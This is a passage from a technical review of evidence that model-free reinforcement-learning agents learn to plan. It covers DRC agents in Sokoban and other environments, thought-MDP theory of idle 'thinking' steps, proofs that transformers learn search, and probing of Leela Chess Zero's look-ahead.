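Agents trained on only 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their own training levels than agents trained on larger sets did, whereas in supervised learning a smaller training set is normally easier to fit. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An agent can learn to solve a level from reward only if it sometimes succeeds there, and a large set of levels provides a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the agent for harder ones.

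This explanation is incomplete, because a random sample of 1,000 levels should contain about the same proportion of easy ones as the full set. Presumably, an agent that practises on many easy levels has to learn methods that work widely, and some of these also work on slightly harder levels. An agent that practises on only a few hundred may instead learn responses that suit just those levels, and then get stuck on the rest. Variety would then encourage general methods in two ways, by making memorised responses less useful and by helping the agent solve levels it otherwise could not. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by starting the agent partway through the solutions of hard levels.

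The experiment also doesn't show whether variety encourages planning in particular, because the researchers measured how many levels the agents solved, and nobody has probed agents trained on the smaller sets. Taufeeque's group found plans in a DRC(1,1) that performed well, so the smaller network can plan. Probing copies of it trained on 1,000 and 900,000 levels would show whether the plans disappear when there are few enough levels to memorise.

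### From four boxes to seven

Guez and colleagues also trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, keeping the board the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% but stayed above 90%, while DRC(1,1)'s fell by 18.5%, to below 80%. I2A, which uses an explicit model, had a reported loss of 34% in the same test.

Going from four boxes to seven on an empty 8×8 board increases the number of arrangements from 38 million to about 35 billion, so DRC(3,3) can't have handled the new levels by recognising positions from training. Its success is consistent with later findings that such networks construct routes for several boxes in parallel and can use the same kernels for additional boxes.

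A good heuristic for moving one box at a time would also work with seven boxes if they didn't get in each other's way. Adding boxes to a small board makes conflicts more likely, so the small loss suggests that the network handles many of these conflicts. Finding out how many would require comparing levels with the same number of boxes but different degrees to which the order of pushes matters.

### Boxworld, Atari and Mini PacMan

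In Boxworld, the agent uses coloured keys to open boxes with matching locks. Each box contains another key, and the right sequence leads to a goal. A key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the level unsolvable. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, the longest solutions had a length of four.

After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%. A network designed to reason about relations between objects solved fewer than 10%. A key can open a matching lock anywhere on the board, so a memory biased towards neighbouring squares should help less than in Sokoban, but the DRC still learned fastest. With more training, however, several methods solved nearly all levels. Varied levels and permanent mistakes evidently did not stop the other networks from doing well, perhaps because the solutions were so short. Training on fewer levels gave results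 that closely resembled those from Sokoban.

The Atari results are mixed. Guez and colleagues picked five games for their "planning flavor": *Alien*, *Asteroids*, *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Up'n Down*. They report the best scores to date on three and competitive scores on the other two, without tuning the agent's settings for Atari. But the DRC clearly beat the LSTM on only two of the games, and each game had only two DRC runs. They call for more work on when the DRC has an advantage.

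Atari probably requires less planning than its reputation suggests. In these experiments, the only variation added at the start of a game was a random wait of up to 30 idle actions, so an agent could practise similar situations many times. Quick reactions also matter a lot. MuZero gained little from additional search on Atari, which is consistent with a limited need for planning.

Mini PacMan looks more like Sokoban, but what an agent can usefully predict is different. The agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can briefly eat them. Guez and colleagues found that the DRC learned their version faster than ResNets and scored higher. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million transitions on random 13×13 mazes and probed it for plans.

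The first probes tested for the concept that had worked in Sokoban, which squares the agent will step onto during the rest of the episode and from which direction. They found little. This may be due to the choice of concept as much as to the agent. To finish a level, the agent has to eat the food on nearly every open square, and the maze then refills, so it will eventually step onto most squares. The direction from which it next enters a square may depend on ghost movements far in the future.

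Probes succeeded when limited to the next 16 steps, and one reading a single square could predict whether the agent would visit it in that time. Probes that also predicted direction did much better when they read a 3×3 patch, so the network may store directions across neighbouring squares or may not store them in this form at all. The decoded squares tended to form connected routes, which developed over time and often led to a power pill or an edible ghost. The agent also seemed to change large parts of its route and consider several routes at once, more than in Sokoban.

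Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They ran no interventions, and a corridor leaves the agent few choices, so even a reactive agent's next moves would be fairly predictable. If the routes are plans, they suggest that the environment influences how far ahead an agent plans. In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a complete solution stays valid, whereas a plan for a whole episode of Mini PacMan would soon be out of date.

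### Foraging with a limited view

The agent sees the entire board in Sokoban, Boxworld and Mini PacMan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* presents ForageWorld, where the agent sees only a 9×11 window of a 96×96 arena, about 1% of the total. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. It eats cows, which appear around fixed places and run out locally as it eats them, so it has to leave and return later. Every episode has a new arena.

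The main agents had a recurrent memory of 512 units and trained for 3 billion steps. In a new arena, they first explored in widening loops, then returned to feeding places by direct routes. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions about where to return. Agents favoured places they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators. Agents without recurrence got trapped in small loops and survived for much less time. These results are good evidence that the agents remember places and use what they remember.

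The main evidence for planning is that a linear decoder could use the memory state to estimate the agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps into the future better than a baseline based on average movement. That baseline is weak because an agent's present position already limits where it can be 50 steps later, and these agents spent about a quarter of their steps asleep. The decoder also worked for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past, as expected if it relied largely on the present position. The units that contributed to past and future estimates differed more at longer intervals, which suggests some information specific to the future, but the agent's current direction of travel might be enough to explain this.

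In addition to receiving reward, the agents were trained to predict their own current position. When the researchers removed this objective and retrained the agents, the decoder's performance fell to chance. The retrained agents did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns changed little. If agents behave in much the same way without decodable future positions, those positions probably don't produce the planning-like behaviour.

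The evidence from the ForageWorld study doesn't meet the standard for decision-time planning. The researchers did not edit the agent's memory to see whether it would go somewhere else, and they did not find the network comparing alternative routes. A heuristic such as "when hungry, return to a recent place with many cows" could produce most of the reported behaviour. ForageWorld clearly requires memory, but it may reduce the value of detailed plans, because an agent can't work out the consequences of events it hasn't seen.

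Foraging may reward some foresight. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues that deciding when to leave a food patch depends on anticipating when it will run out, and that a learned model of the environment helps agents do so. But because those agents are trained separately to predict, their behavior doesn't show whether a model-free agent would learn to make the same predictions.

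### The missing experiment

The environments differ in several ways at once, and researchers have examined them with very different methods.

| Environment | What changes between episodes | Permanent mistakes | Evidence about plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Walls, boxes and targets | Many bad pushes | Probes, interventions and circuit analysis |
| Boxworld | Keys and locked boxes | Using a key on the wrong box | Scores only |
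| Atari | Little at the start | Varies by game | Scores only |
| Mini PacMan | Maze and ghosts | Being caught | Probes only |
| ForageWorld | Arena layout | Death | Behaviour and decoded positions |

The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, partly because researchers have studied it most. No study appears to have varied irreversibility, level diversity and solution length one at a time while measuring the agent's plans. The Boxoban difficulty sets can't replace such an experiment, because their difficulty is based on a network's failures and not on any one of these properties. Bush and colleagues list the role of environment dynamics as a question for future work.

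Sokoban would be a convenient environment for varying irreversibility, level diversity and solution length separately. To vary irreversibility, researchers could train one DRC(3,3) agent under the normal rules and another that can also pull boxes. Pulling would shorten some solutions, so both agents should train on levels whose shortest solution has the same length under either set of rules. To vary diversity, researchers could change the number of training levels while keeping the mix of difficulties fixed. To vary solution length, they could move the targets further away without adding boxes or extra decisions.

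The researchers would then need to compare how much the agents rely on plans, as well as their scores. They could wipe the long-term contents of each agent's path channels and count the levels it could no longer solve. If permanent mistakes make planning worthwhile, that number should be smaller for the agent that can pull boxes. The comparison would be fair only if the agents solved about the same share of levels beforehand, because an agent may lack a plan simply because it has learned little.

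## Why would reward alone teach a network to plan?

A Sokoban agent receives no reward for working out a route. Actor-critic training reinforces actions, so it can favour planning only when planning leads to better actions.

How reward teaches a network to plan depends on whether the computation takes environment steps. A DRC runs its ticks between an observation and the next action, so they use no environment steps and don't reduce the reward. The agent can also get more ticks by standing still or walking in a circle, but this takes environment steps, which bring penalties and delay later rewards.

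### Computation that costs nothing

An agent doesn't choose whether to run its ticks, so training cannot reinforce them as it reinforces actions. It changes them through the gradient. The actor's update, (g − v)∇log π(a), depends on how each weight affected the probability of the chosen action, and in a DRC this effect runs through every tick. If s₁ to s_N are the network's states after each of its N ticks, and θ stands for the weights of the memory layers, then within one environment step

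∇log π(a) = the sum over n of (∂log π(a)/∂s_N) · (∂s_N/∂sₙ) · (∂sₙ/∂θ),

where the last factor covers only the direct effect of the weights at tick n. Suppose the network extends a route by one square at the second tick, the longer route makes a certain push more likely, and the push turns out better than the critic estimated. The update then strengthens the weights that extended the route. Since the network uses these weights at every tick and on every square, it also gets better at extending other routes. Through the network's memory, the gradient also reaches calculations from earlier moves.

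Training the critic may also teach the network to represent its future route. In Sokoban, the return the critic estimates depends mostly on whether the agent will finish and how soon. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged their DRC's memory over the whole board and found that a linear probe could recover at least 95% of the variation in the critic's estimates. They think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on. If so, representing a route makes the critic more accurate, and training could teach the network to do this even before the routes influence its actions. Researchers could test this by stopping the critic's gradient from reaching the memory layers.

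The gradient strengthens any calculation that improves the action, whether it is a heuristic or a plan. Because it changes the network in small steps, it cannot strengthen a route-drawing rule until some rough version of the rule affects what the agent does. Such a version may arise easily, since a filter that copies a marking to the next square is very simple, and a single copy could already help the agent detect that a box is about to run into a wall.

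A DRC always runs the same number of ticks, so it never has to balance reward against the amount of computation it uses. The adaptive policies that Salla and Stepputtis trained do, but only because the researchers added a penalty for depth.

### When thinking is an action

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study agents that must spend time steps to think. They define thinking as taking actions that don't earn reward or affect the environment but lead the agent to earn more reward later.

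Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. A thought Markov decision process, or thought MDP, adds a thought state τ and a set of thought actions. At each time step, the agent chooses either an ordinary action, which affects only the environment, or a thought action, which changes only τ and earns zero reward. The policy depends on both s and τ, so a thought can change what the agent does next. Both kinds of action take one time step, and the discount factor γ applies to both.

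Hanna and Corrado first prove that an optimal policy never takes thought actions. Suppose an optimal policy took k thought actions in state s before taking an ordinary action in thought state τ*. Its value at the start would be γᵏv(s, τ*). The agent could do better by taking the same ordinary action immediately, so the policy could not have been optimal.

Thinking can still appear while the agent is learning. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a procedure that repeatedly estimates the value of the current policy and then switches to the best-looking action in each state. The values it compares are

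r(s, a) + γE[v(s′, τ)] for an ordinary action a, where s′ is the next state, and

γv(s, τ′) for a thought action that leads to τ′.

Policy iteration replaces an ordinary action with a thought only when v(s, τ′) is higher than v(s, τ) by enough to make up for the delay, so the agent must already behave better in thought state τ′ than in τ. Hanna and Corrado conclude that a thought action amounts to a step of policy improvement at the current state. If the agent thinks several times in a row, each thought must bring a further improvement, and the agent stops when the next one would not make up for the delay. Decision-time planning also improves the policy for the current state, but a thought action doesn't have to involve prediction or search.

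A thought action can only switch the agent to behaviour its policy already contains, so whether thinking emerges depends on the initial policy. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten positions, a goal at the right-hand end, two thought states, and γ = 0.9. The initial policy walks away from the goal in the first thought state and towards it in the second. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first thought state switches to the second and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly when the goal is near but still thinks first when the goal is far away. After ten, it walks directly from every position and no longer thinks. If the initial policy had been equally bad in both thought states, switching would have gained nothing.

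Hanna and Corrado prove a related result for agents that learn from experience. Suppose an untrained agent reaches the goal with probability at least p₀ in its first thought state and at least p₁ in its second, and switches to the second with probability at least p_c. Thought actions then lower an upper bound on the difficulty of learning if p_c · p₁ > p₀. For example, if p₀ is 1%, p₁ is 50% and p_c is 10%, thinking raises the guaranteed chance of success from 1% to 5%, which gives the agent many more successes to learn from.

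### A small world where thinking emerges

Hanna and Corrado then built an environment to test whether pre-training could provide a suitable initial policy. An agent on a 5×5 grid could move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a transformer to imitate a demonstrator that output A before walking to the lower right corner and B before walking to the upper left. The demonstrator changed its goal at random. The transformer could see its own earlier outputs, so outputting a letter could change where it went next.

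The researchers then used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to teach the agent a new task. The agent had to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left, and it received a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise. The pre-trained agent learned the task quickly when it could output letters. One trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B, and walked to the second. Agents without pre-training failed to learn the task, whether or not they could output letters.

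A pre-trained agent that could not output letters also learned the task, but much more slowly. Ordinary movements could trigger the behaviour it had learned in pre-training. For example, after moving down two or three times in a row, it tended to continue to the lower right corner. Movements can therefore serve the same function as thoughts when the policy has access to its own history.

For the agent that could output letters, thoughts fell from about 30% of actions to about 15% (roughly two per episode), then levelled off. According to the theory, an optimal policy would use no thoughts, but a real network may keep using them indefinitely if it never learns to do the task directly.

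Hanna and Corrado looked for the same precondition in language models. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate sums in the prompt. These sums raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 5% to 96%, and all the other models improved too. However, the researchers supplied the correct sums, which left the models with only one addition to do. The test shows that a good thought state is very useful, but not that these models would reach one without help.

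### How well does the theory fit a DRC?

Hanna and Corrado distinguish their work from research on DRC agents, where thinking is part of the policy's computation rather than an action it selects. Their theory doesn't cover ticks. It is more relevant to a DRC that delays its first push, if we treat the network's memory as the thought state and an idle step as a thought action, though even then only some of its assumptions hold.

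| Assumption of the theory | DRC agent playing Sokoban |
|---|---|
| The environment does not change while the agent thinks | True, since only the agent can move anything |
| A thought always has the same effect in the same situation | True, since the memory update involves no randomness |
| Rewards are never negative | False, since every step has a penalty |
| The agent can always still earn a positive reward | False once the remaining boxes are stuck |
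| Ordinary actions leave the thought state unchanged | False, since the memory changes at every step |
| The policy can assign any action to any state and thought state | False, since the network has to compute its action |

The assumption about rewards rules out a trivial reason for thinking. If every ordinary action brought a penalty and thinking brought none, an agent would do best to think forever. A DRC agent has no such incentive in the usual version of Sokoban, because an idle step brings the same penalty as any other step.

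The last assumption matters most. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks requires that the agent can skip the thoughts and directly take the action they would have led to. An agent with a lookup table could do this, but a network with few layers may need more computation to find the right push on an unfamiliar board. The best policy such a network can represent may therefore include idle steps, however long it trains. Hanna and Corrado leave agents with limited capacity to future work.

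The theory also assumes that thinking improves the initial policy, but a DRC starts with random weights. Ordinary play could teach the network to benefit from thinking. The network computes during its ticks and while the agent walks to a box, so it gets this computation without taking extra steps, and gradient descent can use it to train a rule for extending routes. Once the network has learned such a rule, an additional step of computation tends to improve its plan, so idle steps become worth taking. No one has tested whether the network learns to extend routes before it learns to use idle steps for thinking.

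### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues found that trained DRC agents do take idle steps. They call it pacing when their DRC(3,3) agent walks in a loop without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps of an episode.

On hard levels, they compared steps inside loops with steps from other episodes at the same time since the start. At the beginning of a loop, the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the matching steps, so the agent tended to enter loops when its plan was poor. During loops, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere, and the plan grew by 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4.

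The agent paced less when it got the computation in another way. Six thinking steps at the start of an episode removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a loop, the researchers made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent 30 steps or more following the path it would have taken after the loop.

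These results are consistent with Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation that training reinforced looping because it gives the network time to plan. But the loops might instead be a side effect of the agent acting too early and turning around when its plan changes. In one level with two equally good routes, it walked three steps to the right, came back, and went left. An agent that turned around whenever its plan changed would also have plans that change quickly during loops, and would loop less if it had time to settle on a plan first.

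The researchers' retraining experiment is better evidence that the reward shapes this behaviour. The original agent could not choose to stand still, so they trained new agents with that option for 800 million steps each. The penalty for moving was always 0.1, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. When the penalty for standing still was lower, the agents stood still more and walked in loops less. The total number of steps they spent standing still or looping stayed about the same.

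Halving the step penalty may do little to make agents take more idle steps for extra computation, because each idle step also delays future rewards. If an agent expects a discounted return of V, one idle step reduces it by 0.1 + 0.03V at the discount factor of 0.97 that Taufeeque and colleagues used. For V = 5, the reduction is 0.25, and halving the penalty lowers it only to 0.20.

The experiment shows that agents learn to idle in the way that loses the least reward, but it doesn't fully establish that they idle in order to compute. A more direct test would be to freeze an agent's memory while it walks its loops, so that time passes without the computation. If pacing helps because of the computation, the agent should then fail more levels.

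Pacing doesn't seem to require an explicit decision to wait. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a loop, but its F1 score was only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. A DRC(1,1) also paces, and thinking steps remove about 60% of its early loops. A ResNet without memory would gain nothing from pacing, just as it gains nothing from thinking steps.

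### When is an idle step worth taking?

The discount factor makes it possible to estimate how much a pause must help. Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a level if it acts now, and p′ if it first idles for k steps. Ignoring step penalties and the rewards for individual boxes, idling multiplies the value of solving the level by 0.97ᵏ. It pays only if

0.97ᵏ · p′ > p, or p′/p > 1/0.97ᵏ.

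Since p′ cannot exceed 1, idling also cannot pay if p is already above 0.97ᵏ.

| Idle steps | Chance of solving must rise by a factor of more than | Cannot pay if the initial chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 91% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.36 | 74% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 54% |

Including the step penalty hardly changes these figures. An agent that never solves the level loses 0.1 at every step until the time limit, whether or not it idles. Solving the level stops these losses, so the penalty works like a somewhat larger reward for finishing, and a delay reduces the value of that reward in the same proportion. The rewards for individual boxes make idling slightly less attractive, because the agent collects some of them even on levels it fails, and idling delays those too.

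By this calculation, training should teach an agent to idle selectively. After 2 billion steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 76.6% of medium levels. Idling for six steps on every level would be worthwhile only if it raised this to about 92%, but six thinking steps raised the success rate by only 4.7%. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of idling, because the agent was already pacing on some levels. The agent had even less to gain from routine idling on its training levels, since it solved 99% of unseen levels from the same unfiltered set. But on a level where the agent has an even chance of making a fatal push, five idle steps are worthwhile if they raise its chance of success from 50% to 59%. The poor plans at the start of loops suggest that the agent idles mostly where it has something to gain.

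Agents can learn a similar trade-off when engineers give them a planner. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) used reward to train a controller to choose between a fast policy, which maps situations straight to actions, and a slower planning program. Every action took one unit of time, and making a plan of k actions took an additional αk, where α sets the planning time per action. The controller also received a measure of the fast policy's uncertainty, based on the outputs of several networks. It reached its goals sooner than agents that always planned or never did. After the fast policy improved through training to imitate the planner, the controller planned less.

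This matches the thought MDP's prediction that thinking should fade as the direct policy catches up. However, Labiosa and Hanna's agent only had to learn when to use its planner, whereas a DRC must also learn how to plan.

### Proofs that transformers can learn to search

Two papers from 2026 prove that reward can teach a simple transformer a step-by-step procedure. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent looking for a goal in a hidden tree. Every node has either k children or none, and the goal is one of the nodes without children, called leaves. The agent starts at the root and sees only the name of its current node and whether that node is a wrong leaf, the goal, or neither. It can go down to any child or back up to the parent. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends without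 reward if it makes an illegal move, such as making the same move twice from the same node.

The natural solution is depth-first search, in which the agent follows a branch to the end and, if it doesn't find the goal, returns to the last node with an untried child. This is the only reliable method because the rules forbid the agent from going back down a branch it has left. If it leaves a branch early, it fails whenever the goal is in the part it hasn't explored.

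Yang and colleagues show that a transformer with two attention heads can carry out this search. Its input is the full record of the agent's moves and observations. One head finds which children the agent has already tried at the current node and makes those moves less likely. The other head makes going up more likely at a wrong leaf and less likely elsewhere. Once the agent has tried every child of a node, the first head has suppressed all the downward moves, so going up becomes the most likely move.

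The main theorems concern whether training finds this solution. All the weights start at zero, and the agent learns by policy gradient in two stages. It first trains on trees of depth one, where every child of the root is a leaf. It learns to return from wrong leaves and avoid repeating itself, and its success rate on these trees gets arbitrarily close to 100%. It still does badly on deeper trees because it hasn't learned to leave an internal node after trying all its children. Its success rate on trees of depth l shrinks in proportion to 1/kˡ⁻¹.

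In the second stage, the agent trains on trees of depth two, and only the weights that suppress repeated moves continue to change. Yang and colleagues prove that for any small error ε, the agent then finds the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in every tree up to a depth L fixed in advance. The required training time grows with kᴸ. In simulations with three children per node, agents trained on depths one and two also succeeded at depths three and four.

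Discounting affects which search the agent learns. When some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, a suitable discount factor makes it optimal to try the most likely branches first. Without discounting, every search that always succeeds has the same return, however long it takes. Yang and colleagues prove that searching in order of likelihood is optimal with suitable discounting, but show only by simulation that training finds this search.

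The agent searches by physically moving down each branch, and its record of past moves keeps track of where it has been. This is not decision-time planning, since the agent doesn't evaluate predicted consequences before it acts. The method also depends on being able to go back. A Sokoban agent that explored by trial and error would often trap a box on its first attempt, so it has to reject bad pushes before making them. In pacing, the agent moves to gain computing time rather than to test a route.

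In the other paper, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the intermediate steps appear in the text the model generates. A one-layer transformer receives the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, along with a starting point on one of them. It has to name the end of that chain and is rewarded only for the final answer. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can always answer in a single step, but a one-layer model can succeed by writing out the chain one point at a time.

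Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient teaches the model this method if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then also succeeds on longer examples. If these easy examples are too rare, training barely changes the model, even after a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Inefficient methods, such as wandering back and forth until the model reaches the end by chance, could earn nearly the same reward, but training from easy examples favours the direct method.

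This task is simpler than search, because each point has only one link forward and the model never has to choose between routes. In both papers, the model masters short problems first. This fits Guez and colleagues' suggestion that a large set of Sokoban levels provides a natural curriculum.

### What no theory yet predicts

The transformers in these proofs are much easier to analyse than a DRC. Yang and colleagues' agent receives a complete record of its search as input, and most entries in its attention matrices are fixed at zero. A DRC has to create its own record and learn to maintain the memory that holds it. It also has to learn what a push would do, whereas the agent in the tree can try a branch.

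Taufeeque and colleagues have worked out much of how one trained DRC stores and extends its plans, but only by examining the finished network. Nobody predicted from theory that it would draw routes from both ends or keep near and distant moves in separate channels. Nor can anyone say from theory how many ticks, layers or training levels a DRC needs before it learns to plan instead of relying on heuristics. Theorists might begin with a much smaller case, such as a recurrent convolutional network that moves one box along a corridor, and try to prove when policy gradient would strengthen a filter that extends a route.

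The incentive to pace is easier to test. If agents pace because the computation is worth the delay, the discount factor should affect how often they do it. At a discount factor of 0.99, five idle steps are worthwhile if they raise the chance of solving a level by a factor of more than 1.05. At 0.9, they must raise it by a factor of more than 1.69. A DRC agent trained at 0.9 should therefore pace much less than an otherwise identical agent trained at 0.99, although it might still plan just as much during its ticks.

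## Do large chess networks look ahead without a search program?

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Its policy network can also play alone, by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) mention a bot that plays this way and has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The bot runs no search program, so any look-ahead must happen inside the network.

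The version that researchers have studied is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters, roughly 50 times as many as DeepMind's DRC(3,3). It represents each of the 64 squares as a token with its own list of 768 numbers. Its activations therefore have the same layout as the board, as in the DRC, but its attention mechanism can carry information between any two squares in a single layer. It has no recurrence, so all its computation on a position happens in one pass.

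Leela's training limits what it can reveal about model-free agents, because reward alone did not produce this network. An earlier Leela network played games against itself, using tree search to choose each move, and the developers trained the new network to imitate the search. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain, the target probability for move a in position s is its share of the search's visits,

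N(s, a) / Σ_b N(s, b),

where N(s, a) is the number of times the search tried a from s. The search tries a move more often if the positions that follow it look good, so the target already takes consequences into account. Leela therefore shows what a network can absorb from a search program, not what it would learn from reward alone.

The target also carries much more information than a reward. An actor-critic agent gets feedback on how well one move turned out, while Leela's network receives a recommended probability for every legal move. It can therefore learn to play a surprising sacrifice without first finding it by chance. However, this training doesn't force the network to look ahead, since it might match the search's recommendations by recognising familiar patterns, like the perfect imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined.

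### Signs of the player's next move

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next move. In one of their puzzles, White wins by putting a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looked ahead would represent the rook's move to h4 while choosing the knight's move to g6.

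To find such a representation, the researchers used activation patching, a kind of causal intervention. They corrupted each position by adding, removing or moving one piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the correct first move. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position. If this made Leela much less likely to play the correct move, Leela had been relying on information at that square. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

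The corrupted square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the late ones. Both results are unsurprising, because the corrupted square is the only difference in the input, and the network computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. But in the middle layers, the square where the third move lands was also unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares averaged 0.55.

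The researchers also traced how this information reaches the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. One head in layer 12, called L12H12, often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

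Other heads seem to help the network compute what a future move would achieve. The researchers found that 78 of the 360 heads have attention patterns resembling the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the move's landing square, but left the link to its starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the study's best evidence that the network uses the consequences of a future move and doesn't only record where the piece will go.

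Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move. The probe compares the activations at the first move's landing square with those at every other square, using a formula modelled on the attention weights of L12H12. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. A stricter control would use a weaker chess network, which might also contain features that correlate with the third move.

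### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

The 92% figure applies to a selected set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line of play. To remove the easier ones, they discarded every puzzle where a small chess network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept only those where Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves and the small network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

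These filters make look-ahead easier to find. A puzzle that a small network can't solve probably needs more than simple heuristics, and a forced reply makes the third move predictable. In an ordinary position with several reasonable continuations, there may be no single third move to decode. The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their results don't show how often it does so in normal play, and they can't show what happens when it gets a puzzle wrong, because the filters removed those cases.

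The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there. Most of the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. For head L12H12 the comparison reversed, and the 4,095 other weights mattered more than the one that links the third move to the first. This head may therefore be a mechanism for sacrifices rather than a general means of looking ahead.

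The researchers filtered the corrupted positions similarly, choosing changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the small network, to find what the larger network does differently. This is a sensible way to look for a sophisticated mechanism, but the size of the effects is weak evidence of how much Leela relies on that mechanism overall.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

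*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines in the same network. Probes detected information about the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth). Their accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but better than that of probes on a random network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move also changed the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, and that the seventh is close to its limit.

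How much a future move matters depends heavily on the position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. When the opponent captures on the first move's landing square and the third move goes elsewhere, L12H12 is the most important head. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active when there is no mate.

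This could mean that the network has separate tricks for different tactical patterns, but some of its components seem to work at more than one distance into the future. L12H12 responds to similar patterns whether they occur in moves one to three or three to five, and it can carry information from the fifth move's landing square as well as the third's. The plan extension kernels in the Sokoban network are also reusable. The evidence in chess is less complete because nobody has worked out how Leela's network computes the future moves that these heads carry.

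Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela chose with a probability of about one half each. The first moves of the two lines landed on different squares, as did the third moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. L12H12 appeared to carry information separately along each line.

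The network therefore represents parts of two possible futures at once, but the result doesn't show that it compares them as a search program would. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves will tend to strengthen the other. The network could score each move independently, with the comparison happening only when the scores are converted into probabilities. That would count as search if each score reflected predicted consequences rather than the recognition of a promising pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or performs sophisticated pattern matching.

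### When later layers override the solution

Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output layers to activations from an earlier layer. To adapt it to Leela, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and kept the steps that rescale the activations. This shows which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at the earlier layer.

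The intermediate policies played recognisable chess and improved with depth. In a tournament, the policy from layer 5 was rated 993, the one from layer 10 was rated 1082, and the one from layer 13, the second-to-last layer (numbering starts at 0), was rated 1670. The full network was rated 2268, so most of the improvement after layer 5 came in the last few layers.

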